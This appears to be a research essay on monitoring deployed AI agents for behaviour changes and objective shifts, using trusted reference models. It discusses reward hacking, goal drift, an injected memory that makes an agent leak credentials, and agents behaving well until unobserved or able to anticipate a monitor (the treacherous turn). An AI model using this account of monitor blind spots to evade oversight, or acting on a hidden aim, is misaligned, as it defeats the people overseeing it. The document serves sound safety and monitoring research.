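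Log-probability tracking might have missed the compiler error. If the server calculated the probabilities correctly and then chose the wrong token, the reported probabilities would have looked normal.

The routing fault would have been hard to detect with occasional probes. Even if 16% of requests had been misrouted for a whole day, only about four of 24 hourly probes would have reached the wrong servers, and the daily average would have moved by about a sixth of the full difference. Replaying a random sample of real traffic through Token-DiFR, with a separate score for each server, would have been much more likely to detect the fault.

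A second set of problems, in spring 2026, came from the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent to three changes. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning. It introduced a bug that discarded most of the agent's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour. It also added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of the agent's messages. Customers who used the models directly were unaffected, so probes sent directly to the models would not have detected the problems.

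A reference could have flagged the lost reasoning only if it had received the complete session. A copy that received the shortened history would have been missing the same reasoning. This complicates the usual advice to give an open-loop reference the same input as the agent, because here the fault was in the input. The monitor would have to keep its own record of the session and compare it with what the software sent to the model.

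### Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers users on the social network X, had three incidents in 2025 that involved its system prompt. In February, it briefly censored sources about Elon Musk and Donald Trump spreading misinformation. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025), an xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had made an unapproved change to the prompt.

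In May 2025, Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat quotes xAI as saying that someone had modified the prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports that the change bypassed xAI's review process. In July, Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from Grok's instructions, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Chauvin and colleagues note that xAI blamed the July incident on a bad update.

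For the February and May changes, the best reference would probably have been a text file containing the last approved prompt. A program could have compared it with the prompt Grok was receiving and raised an alarm at any difference. This method has almost no false alarms and needs no second model. It would not have helped in July if the update had gone through the normal process, because the live prompt would then have matched the approved one. Comparing the live prompt with the previous version would have flagged that change, but it would also have flagged every intended update.

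A second copy of Grok with the approved prompt could also have revealed the May change, since nothing in that prompt would have led it to keep bringing up South Africa. But many monitoring systems would presumably load the current prompt automatically, to avoid an alarm after every routine edit. The copy would then have received the unauthorized instruction too and predicted the same replies. A reference should therefore receive new instructions only after someone has approved them. Outside tests of xAI's models would probably have missed all three incidents, because the altered prompts were for the version of Grok on X.

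After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts and announced a team to watch for problems around the clock. Outsiders can therefore object to a bad instruction, but they can't confirm that the published text is the one in use.

### Changed but not necessarily worse

None of these methods shows whether a change matters. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged a model hosted by the company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved the model to another hardware provider after a machine failed. One of the suspected changes in the log-probability study was probably a superficial change in how the service converted tokens to text. Both alarms were correct, but a customer might not have needed to act on either.

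The size of a difference is not a reliable guide to its harm either. Anthropic's line about message length would have made Claude Code's output obviously different from the old version's, because the line was meant to shorten messages. The harm was that coding quality also fell, by 3% on one evaluation. Several weeks of internal tests had not revealed this, and Anthropic found it only by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations. With a change detector, the company could have known when to start looking, but it would still have needed those evaluations.

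Token-DiFR can also miss bad behavior, which is a more serious problem for a monitor meant to catch it. An unchanged agent can start behaving worse because its circumstances change, like the one that was always disposed to skip photos in the Christmas rush. The trusted copy then chooses the same tokens as the agent, so the average gap stays at its normal level.

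## When changed behavior is evidence of a changed objective

A monitor can show that the refund agent has stopped asking for photos, and a change detector can show that the supplier has replaced its model, but the shop still doesn't know whether the agent is now trying to achieve something else.

An agent's objective is what its behavior is directed at. An objective shift is a change in that objective, not in how the agent pursues it. This definition doesn't depend on whether a language model really wants anything. In *Technical Report*, a study of agents that stray from their goals, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that treating a complex system as a rational agent with goals can give useful predictions. If "it is trying to close complaints quickly" predicts the refund agent's actions in new situations better than "it is trying to pay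 valid claims", then for a monitor's purposes the agent's objective is to close complaints quickly.

### What else can change an agent's behavior

The simplest alternative to an objective shift is a change in circumstances. If the shop's upload page breaks, the agent may refund customers without a photo because it can't get one. Once the page works again, the agent goes back to asking for photos.

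An agent can also become worse at pursuing the same objective. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, use "behavioral drift" to describe what programming agents do when they repeat an action without progress or submit a repair without testing it. Their monitor finds such steps with fixed rules, and a second model suggests what to do next. On difficult software problems, this raised the success rate of an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 13% to 28%. The advice could hardly have helped so much if the agent had stopped trying to repair the software.

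In a long conversation, an agent can lose track of its goal even if nobody has changed its model or instructions. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. In commitment drift, the intention is missing from the later context. In binding drift, the goal and the thing it concerns are both still there, but the model no longer connects them. The refund agent might lose the photo rule altogether, or keep it but apply it to the wrong order. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, one cause is that software often compresses a long history to save space, which can silently erase parts of it. Such drift may redirect the agent for the rest of the conversation, but a new conversation starts without the history that caused it.

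Finally, the objective may have been wrong from the start. Suppose the agent has always aimed to close complaints quickly, but asked for photos because the payment tool rejected refunds without them. If an update removes that check, the agent stops asking for photos, even though its objective hasn't changed.

The table shows how behavior and objective can change separately, for an agent that originally aimed to pay valid claims.

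| | Objective unchanged | Objective changed to closing complaints quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Behavior unchanged** | The agent asks for photos to check the damage | The agent asks for photos because the payment tool requires them |
| **Behavior changed** | The agent skips photos because the upload page is broken | The agent skips photos because a refund ends the complaint sooner |

If the agent keeps asking for photos only because the payment tool requires them, there is no mismatch to investigate. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves a similar point about models in training, where a program checks their answers. If two situations produce the same training record, but the model is exploiting the checker's errors in only one of them, a monitor that uses only that record cannot distinguish them, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

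Even a visible change in behavior may just be another way of doing the same job. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares an agent's run with a set of acceptable runs. It defines the start of drift as the step after which the run no longer fits any of them. It also notes that a drifting agent can return to useful steps for a while, so a few normal actions don't show that the problem is over.

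### Many objectives fit the same actions

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. A reward function represents an objective mathematically by assigning a number to each action in each situation. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) identified the basic difficulty that many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. A trivial example is a function that gives every action the same reward, which makes any behavior optimal.

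Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit a given policy. They assumed an agent that chooses better actions more often, with a known amount of randomness λ. The rewards that fit are

f(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here f(s, a) is the reward for action a in situation s, T gives the probability of each next situation s′, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The value v(s) is the total reward the agent expects from situation s onward. An observer can estimate the policy π and T from a long record, but not v. Every choice of v produces a reward that fits the policy perfectly, so with 1,000 situations, 1,000 numbers remain undetermined.

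Suppose the refund agent asks for a photo in 99% of claims and refunds the other 1% at once, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9 (all numbers are invented). The table shows two rewards that fit this behavior equally well. In the last column, photos never arrive, and the claim closes without one whatever the agent does.

| Reward | Photo requests while uploads work | Photo requests when uploads fail |
|---|---|---|
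| 4.6 points for asking for a photo | 99% | 99% |
| 5.1 points for a refund with a photo on file | 99% | 50% |

For this kind of agent, an advantage of 4.6 points makes an action e^4.6, or about 99, times as likely as the alternative. The 5.1 points for a documented refund arrive one step later, so when the agent decides, they are worth 0.9 × 5.1, which is also about 4.6. While uploads work, no amount of data can distinguish the two rewards. When uploads fail, asking no longer leads to a documented refund, so an agent with the second reward becomes indifferent between asking and the alternative.

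Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that this remedy works more generally. If an observer knows the policies for the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with different discounts, the reward is determined up to a constant. But the shop can't assume the reward stayed the same when it compares the agent before and after a suspected objective shift, so it would have to vary the agent's circumstances within a period too short for the objective to change.

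Other methods of inferring rewards also assume that something stays fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on inferring rewards from imperfect people assumed that their policies don't change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) allows the policy to change while the agent learns, and reports good results on simple motion-planning problems. However, its method infers a single reward that the agent is learning to pursue, so it would have to be modified to detect when the reward itself changes.

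Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that an observer doesn't need the exact reward if all the candidates lead to the same outcome in the intended use. One example is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is any function of the situation that is zero once the task ends. This doesn't change the best policy in any environment. In the shop, it could mean awarding points when a photo arrives and taking equivalent points away when the claim closes. The shop therefore only has to distinguish objectives that would make the agent act differently in situations it may meet. This is easier for an agent with three tools than for one that can use all the shop's software.

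### A different aim or a worse plan

The calculation above assumes that the agent is reasonably good at getting what it wants. Without this assumption, the problem becomes much harder. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behavior as the product of a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy:

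p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward, some planner would produce that policy from that reward. The refund agent's objective may be to pay only valid claims, but it can no longer check them correctly. Its objective may instead be to close complaints, which it does efficiently. In principle, its objective could even be to keep every customer waiting, which it does very badly.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior doesn't identify its objective, because some absurd explanations are also very simple. For example, the agent might have no objective and follow a fixed routine, or its objective might be to perform exactly the actions it performs. For any sensible explanation, there is also one of similar complexity in which the agent has the opposite objective and plans against it. Observing the agent in more environments can resolve the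 ambiguity that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied, but it doesn't necessarily resolve this one.

Their argument shows that observers need assumptions about competence that don't come from behavior alone. People often make such assumptions about each other, and usually agree on them. The shop could reasonably assume that an agent which still resolves complicated delivery disputes hasn't forgotten how to ask for a photo. If the agent's work has become worse everywhere, lost competence is a better explanation than a changed objective.

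### When the assumed behavior model is slightly wrong

Even a good assumption about how agents turn aims into actions will be somewhat inaccurate. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that when an observer infers a reward from human behavior, a tiny error in the assumed behavior model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

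The theorem covers continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any assumed model and any finite set of recorded actions, the researchers construct a true policy that is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation. An observer who uses the model to find the best-fitting reward still gets the wrong one, with a squared error of more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. Each recorded action is the most likely one under the true policy, so the error isn't due to an unlucky sample.

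The construction changes the policy only at the exact actions in the record, where it can add very narrow peaks of probability that barely affect the policy as a whole. But the observer fits the reward to those same actions, so the peaks can completely change the reward it infers.

Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, and they also proved a more encouraging result:

average squared reward error ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence

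The KL divergence is between the true policy and the assumed one, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant c is larger when the probabilities of actions respond more sharply to the reward. The bound requires strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if a person already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Many kinds of human bias satisfy this condition, but the researchers give a simple navigation problem that doesn't.

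The bound gets weaker as c gets smaller. A divergence of 0.014 nats, the size of the file-deletion change discussed earlier, allows a squared error of up to 0.28 if c is 0.1, but up to 28 if c is 0.001. In experiments with grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, including one with human players, small model errors did not cause large reward errors. Both theorems assume that only one reward fits the data, so they do not address the ambiguity described above.

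The negative theorem doesn't apply directly to the refund agent, because the agent's tool calls are discrete. Still, a small divergence from the reference simulation isn't enough to conclude that the agent's objective has changed only a little.

### What would count as evidence

Changed behavior is evidence of an objective shift to the extent that it is more likely after a shift than under other explanations. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 in 100 lasting changes in an agent's behavior comes from an objective shift. Half of all shifts would make the refund agent skip photos, as would 5% of the other causes. Skipped photos are then ten times as likely after a shift as after another cause, so observing them raises the probability of a shift from 1% to about 9%.

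The shop can learn more from situations where the two objectives lead to different actions. For example, some valid, well-documented claims are above the agent's refund limit. The agent can pass them to a colleague, who needs two days, or reject them immediately. An agent whose objective is to close complaints quickly would reject them, while one that skips photos because of a broken upload page would have no reason to. If half of all shifts in objective but only 1% of the other causes led to such rejections, observing them would raise the probability of a changed objective from 9% to about 83%. This calculation treats the two observations as independent once the cause is known, and assumes that the agent doesn't behave differently because it recognizes a test.

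A reviewer who suspects an objective shift should therefore look for cases that the innocent explanations can't account for.

### An early test with a trusted policy

The traffic experiment by Pan and colleagues was part of Polynomaly, an early direct test of whether a trusted policy can be used to detect reward hacking. They had found that larger policies sometimes switched abruptly to exploiting a flawed reward, and the results of smaller policies gave little warning of this. In Polynomaly, a detector therefore has to find the bad policies without access to the true reward.

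For each of five tasks, the researchers trained policies of different sizes on the same flawed reward. One researcher labeled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with the other policies' true rewards, and they left out the ambiguous ones. A small or medium-sized policy served as the trusted reference. One reference had a single layer of four artificial neurons.

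The detector scored each policy by either the mean or the range (largest minus smallest) of its distances from the trusted policy. In the pandemic simulation, it measured the distance at every step over 32 runs. The last three columns give the AUROC.

| Task and flaw in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, goals wrongly weighted | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
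| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, goals wrongly weighted | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

No detector was good on every task. Mean Jensen-Shannon distance was the best detector on the bottleneck task but did worse than chance in the pandemic simulation. The range of Hellinger distances did very well in the pandemic simulation. One possible reason is that the larger pandemic policies imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller ones. If the policies disagreed strongly on only a few days, an average over 200 days would hide the difference but the range would not. Without labeled examples of bad policies, an operator wouldn't know which score to choose.

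The samples were also very small. The first merging task had only seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, so the 81.0% means the detector correctly ranked 17 of the 21 possible pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy. With three acceptable policies, the false-alarm rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the test can't show whether a detector would be usable on a busy system.

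Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F-1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problematic policies caught. On the first merging task, it was 0.824 for all three detectors. Flagging all ten policies would have given the same score, since 70% of the alarms would be correct and no problematic policy would escape:

2 × 0.7 × 1 / (0.7 + 1) ≈ 0.824

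Polynomaly is weaker evidence about objective shifts than about reward hacking in general. The small trusted policy and the large problematic ones were trained on the same flawed reward, and the large ones exploited it better because they were more competent. Nobody changed an agent's objective. The labels also describe how well the policies performed, not what they aimed at.

Later researchers have used these environments mostly to prevent reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a base policy, which serves as the reference. They call a proxy reward reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy visits, and they say reward hacking occurs when optimizing that proxy leads to worse true performance than the base policy's. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this definition,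 again to train better policies. Some detection work has moved away from trusted policies. For example, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) looks for signs of tampering in statistics of the reward itself, such as sudden jumps.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that anomaly detection based on simple states and how often an agent visits them is inherently insufficient for large language models, and that diagnosis now requires examining their internal states. The survey doesn't test this judgment by running a trusted reference beside a modern agent. But Polynomaly's results were uneven even on much simpler policies, which gives little reason to expect action distances alone to be enough for modern agents.

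### Goal drift in a simulated fund

Arike and colleagues studied a change in direction within a single run. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund in quarterly steps. The system prompt told them either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. News articles and client emails then pushed them toward the other goal, without directly instructing them to change.

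The researchers made a closed-loop comparison of each run with a baseline run of the same agent without the pressure. If the baseline agent put 80% of its available money into stocks that fitted its goal and the pressured agent put in 60%, the drift score was 0.2.

Four models from 2024 all drifted to some degree. When prompted to maximize profits, they scored between 0.51 and 0.93 under pressure, where 1 is the maximum. A more emphatic prompt to pursue only that goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

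In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profits temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters, though it sometimes failed to sell stocks left over from the temporary phase. Across the models, drift was generally larger in omissions than in actions. A monitor that checks only the agent's actions can easily miss omissions, because they produce no tool call.

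Most of the drift disappeared when the researchers replaced the temporary phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token, so the length of the history was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own past replies with random text, drift grew with the number of such replies. These results suggest that the models were continuing the pattern of their earlier behavior, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

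### Inherited drift

A follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models in the same fund, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, these newer models kept to the profit goal for all 30 steps under pressure. Only GPT-4o-mini, included for comparison, drifted.

The researchers then let the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognized the right goal but struggled to act on it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a harder version, the inherited history included a temporary goal that lasted 32 steps, and only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps.

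Some of this may not be a change of objective. In the harder version, many models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the old ones. The researchers count this as drift, but lost competence explains it at least as well, since a model could understand its goal and forget half of the task. The prompt's wording also mattered. GPT-5-mini followed the goal perfectly only when the prompt specified that its budget included the stocks it already held.

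In another experiment, the researchers rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps to give the agent the opposite goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, so the fault was that their behavior did not change. If the shop changed its refund policy in the middle of a long session, a monitor with a baseline from before the change could report that an agent still following the old policy was behaving normally.

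The task also affects how much drift models inherit. In a simulated emergency room, agents had instructions to treat insured patients first, but messages and deaths in the queue pushed them to treat the sickest first. Of the models that took over from a drifting GPT-4o-mini, only Qwen3-235B continued to drift notably. The score measures obedience to the prompt, so an agent that decided to save more lives would have scored worse.

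These experiments used a few runs per condition, simple choices between two goals, and models that are no longer the newest. The goals also came from the prompt, whereas a lasting change in objective could come from training. The experiments are good evidence that a history can redirect an unchanged model, but they don't measure how often a deployed agent acquires a new objective.

### Why the reference may need a clean history

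Menon and colleagues didn't run a monitor beside their agents, so the following is an inference from their results. Suppose the refund agent has skipped the photo in the last thirty claims of a long session. An open-loop reference that uses a copy of the same model receives those thirty examples too. If they led the agent to skip the photo again, they will probably lead the copy to predict the same, so there will be no mismatch. A different model may also adopt the pattern, as several did when they took over from GPT-4o-mini. A reference that resists inherited drift would be more useful, but the shop would have to test whether it does.

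A clean copy would receive the original instructions, the current complaint and the relevant order records, but none of the agent's earlier replies. It would probably ask for a photo, and the difference between its response and the agent's would reveal the drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that goal drift is hard to detect in real time because it emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible. A clean copy avoids part of this difficulty because it doesn't see the earlier steps that could make the next one look normal.

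*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to find harmful entries in an agent's memory, the notes it keeps between tasks. The method returns to the moment before an action, neutralizes one memory, and continues both the original and the altered version with the same model, random seed and tool state. In one example, an airline-booking agent retrieves five memories. One looks suspicious but is harmless, while a routine-looking one contains an attacker's payment address. The agent leaks the customer's credentials unless the routine-looking memory is neutralized. Testing each memory takes a separate run, so *DriftGuard* does this in advance and trains a faster model to estimate the results during live use.

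The shop could use similar comparisons to narrow down why its agent skips photos. The table lists the prediction expected from each reference, assuming the clean history keeps customer messages and tool error messages.

| Cause of the skipped photos | Current model, same history | Current model, clean history | Launch model, clean history |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's earlier skips | Skip | Ask | Ask |
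| Retraining | Skip | Skip | Ask |
| Broken upload page | Skip | Skip | Skip |

Cleaning the history can itself create mismatches. If the agent has already told a customer that no photo is necessary, a copy without that history will ask for one, and the reviewer will have to read the conversation to understand why the two differ. Causes can also overlap. For instance, the agent might start skipping the photo request because the upload page is broken, then keep skipping it after somebody repairs the page.

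If the comparisons point to retraining as the cause, the shop still has to find out whether the new model has a different objective or is worse at achieving the old one. It could give both models the valid claims above the refund limit and check whether the new one rejects them.

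## Could such a monitor catch an objective shift in a capable agent?

A reviewer can settle most doubts about the refund agent by giving it a few valid claims above its refund limit. A more capable agent is harder to check. It may do work that its reviewers can't judge, and it may know that someone is comparing it with a reference. The argument that a reference would still catch a shift in its objective has five premises:

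1. A reference with the right objective exists.
2. The reference predicts the agent well enough that ordinary work causes few mismatches.
3. A shifted objective shows in the agent's actions before it causes serious harm.
4. The resulting divergence stands out from harmless change.
5. Reviewers can tell which divergences come from a shift.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the argument can be weak even if each premise is plausible. The 80% is an invented figure, and a premise can hold for one task and fail for another.

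### Whose objective the reference has

The shop can't look up a model's objective, and many objectives can produce the same behavior, so a launch version with the wrong objective could pass most checks. The shop would then use that version as the standard for every later one.

But the first premise is stronger than the monitor needs. A reference has to predict acceptable actions in the situations the agent will meet, and why it predicts them doesn't matter. A small predictor will output a photo request because the logs people checked are full of such requests. This is good enough for cases of broken mugs. For an agent that runs all the shop's software, nobody has checked logs that cover most of what it will do, so the shop has to trust the reference in untested situations.

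If the shop only wants to know whether the agent has changed, comparing it with the launch version requires even less. Even if the launch version was flawed, the comparison can reveal new flaws, though not those the launch version already had.

### A copy or an independent model

The second premise is in tension with the first. A copy of the agent was the best predictor in most of the tests in *LEAP*. But a copy shares the agent's flaws, and if the shop updates both, the copy changes with the agent. Freezing the copy at launch prevents the second problem, but after a few upgrades to the agent, the copy is a weaker model than the agent it monitors.

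A weaker model of independent origin has fewer of the agent's flaws, but it disagrees with the agent wherever the agent is better. Suppose each step has one best action, which the agent takes with probability a and the reference predicts with probability r. Whenever exactly one of them is right, there is a mismatch, so

mismatch rate ≥ |a − r|

If the agent is right at 95% of steps and the reference at 80%, they differ at at least 15% of steps. If they differ at exactly 15%, the agent is right at every step where they differ. Improving the agent to 99% raises the minimum to 19%.

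Kim, Garg and colleagues found a similar effect in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grading model overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones, because it marked a correct answer as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

A mathematical discovery is an extreme example of the problem. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which had stumped mathematicians for 80 years, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026). The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows, which would make a suitably scaled square grid close to the best arrangement. The Decoder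 reports that the model's arrangement gains roughly 1% more pairs with each doubling of the number of points, and that the model used tools from algebraic number theory instead of geometry. The mathematician Noga Alon, whose reaction OpenAI published, called the answer "surprising".

A weaker reference simulation would presumably have predicted variations on the grid or attempts to prove Erdős right. It would have assigned a low probability to the move into number theory, so the divergence would have been large at the most valuable part of the work. This is a guess, since no such reference appears in the accounts of the discovery.

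For a proof, the company can check the result instead of predicting the steps. It can also limit the comparison to behavior that shouldn't depend on skill. Even a weak model that can't predict an agent's use of number theory in a geometry problem can predict that the agent has no reason to open the payroll or email a stranger. Limiting the comparison this way restores a low mismatch rate, but it makes the reference more like a list of forbidden actions. It also misses harm in the skilled work itself, such as a flaw in a program that the reference isn't good enough to recognize.

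The same conflict arises in training. Opryshko and colleagues point out that keeping an agent close to a safe reference suppresses legitimate improvement along with reward hacking. In their tests on simulated robots, a policy frozen after its safe early training did much worse than policies that kept learning.

### How similar different models' errors are

The shop could try to avoid the dilemma by choosing a reference that is as capable as the agent but comes from another company. The more often the two models make the same mistakes, the less independent that reference would be. Researchers have measured such shared mistakes on exam questions, forecasts and judging tasks, but these studies did not cover agents' actions.

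The results are discouraging. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. On one leaderboard of 71 models, Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

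*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight model was only 0.07.

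A formula from survey statistics converts such correlations into a number of independent opinions:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here, n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that at a correlation of 0.5, no number of similar auditors is equivalent to more than two independent ones. The last row of the table comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), where all nine judges were wrong on the same 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole test would have been less than one.

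| Judges | Number | Average error correlation | Independent opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| The six plus five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Panel of nine models | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

People may provide a more independent check than another model does. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

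Low correlation is not enough, however, because an independent reference can also be a bad one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two checkers both accept the same false claim. The formula also works for two references that both fail to flag a harmful action:

both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of harmful actions that each misses. Suppose a strong reference misses 20%. Adding a second strong one with the same miss rate and a correlation of 0.56 leaves 13% that both miss. Adding a weak one that misses 40%, with a correlation of 0.07, leaves 9%. If the weak one misses 60%, the figure is back at 13%, and its independence has gained nothing.

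Gorbett and colleagues found that two models' errors can become less correlated with little change in how often both accept the same false claim. They tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, reading the models' judgments from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the judgments, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

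Giving the references different information may help more than giving them different makers. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated three reviewers who approved an action if two of them agreed, and planted a fault in their shared evidence. Changing only the reviewers' models reduced unsafe approvals from 97.3% to 96.8%, while separate sources of evidence reduced them to 6.7%. This result was largely to be expected because the fault was in the evidence, but it suggests a sensible design for the shop, in which one reference reads the conversation and another uses the warehouse's records.

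Each added reference also brings more false alarms. If an alarm from any reference triggers a review, a weak one that is wrong at about a third of steps will overwhelm the reviewers, however independent it is. The dilemma is therefore manageable for narrow work, where even a small model predicts well, but remains largely unsolved for open-ended work.

### An agent that waits

The third premise is that the agent's actions reveal a shift before serious harm occurs. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a case in which they wouldn't, which he called the treacherous turn. An AI system has an aim that its makers would reject. While the system is weak, cooperating serves that aim, because its makers would correct it or switch it off if it misbehaved. Once it is strong enough that they can't, it has no more reason to cooperate, and its conduct changes even though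 its aim has not.

By the definition used here, this isn't an objective shift at all, so before the turn there is no shift to find. A good record doesn't help either. The evidence from a record depends on the ratio

P(good record | acceptable aim) / P(good record | waiting)

and if a waiting agent behaves well, both probabilities are close to 1. A year of perfect refunds would then leave the shop's suspicion exactly where it started.

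Comparing the agent with a copy of itself might not reveal a change in its behavior, even as the change happens. The copy has the same objective and, in an open-loop comparison, receives the same history, so it could predict the new behavior. A small predictor trained on older logs would not predict it, so its predictions would differ from what the agent did, but only once the harmful behavior had begun.

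A capable agent might also work out what the reference will predict, and could then act as expected until conditions change. Models already recognize many tests as tests, so designers shouldn't assume that an agent won't recognize this kind of comparison.

Bostrom's case was a thought experiment, but much simpler agents also behave differently when nobody is watching. In one of the grid games that Opryshko and colleagues used, the shortest route to the goal crosses a square where the agent loses points if a supervisor is present. The designers want the agent to avoid the square at all times, but an ordinary learning agent crossed it when the supervisor was absent. It had only learned when crossing carried no penalty, and had no plan to deceive anyone. In the version used for safe early training, the supervisor is always present, so a baseline recorded there would contain no sign of the problem.

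The best reply to the treacherous turn is that an agent has to behave well while it waits. As long as its actions match those of a good reference, most of them are acceptable, whatever its aim. The damage depends on what it can do between when it first departs from the reference and when the shop responds. Suppose the agent can refund up to $50 without approval, a limit that prevents it from emptying the account with a single refund. It then starts paying every claim immediately. The shop keeps a score for the photo step, set to detect a rise in immediate refunds from 1% to 10%. Each immediate refund adds ln(0.10/0.01), or 2.3, to the score. Starting from zero, the score reaches the alarm threshold of 13.8 after six refunds, when the shop has lost at most $300.

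The limit on irreversible actions provides much of the protection, and comparison with the reference adds to it by catching a series of small departures. Neither helps much if the agent does harm through work that looks normal when compared with the reference.

In many shifts, the agent probably isn't waiting to act. An agent that shifts because of drift from a long history, or retraining that goes wrong, has no particular reason to hide it, so the premise is much more plausible in those cases. Even then there may be little warning. For example, Pan and colleagues found abrupt changes in behavior in four of nine tasks.

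### Telling a shift from harmless change

Even if the agent visibly diverges from the simulation, the cause will usually be harmless, such as an update from its supplier, a change in customers or a new product in the shop. A capable agent that keeps finding better methods produces even more of these harmless divergences.

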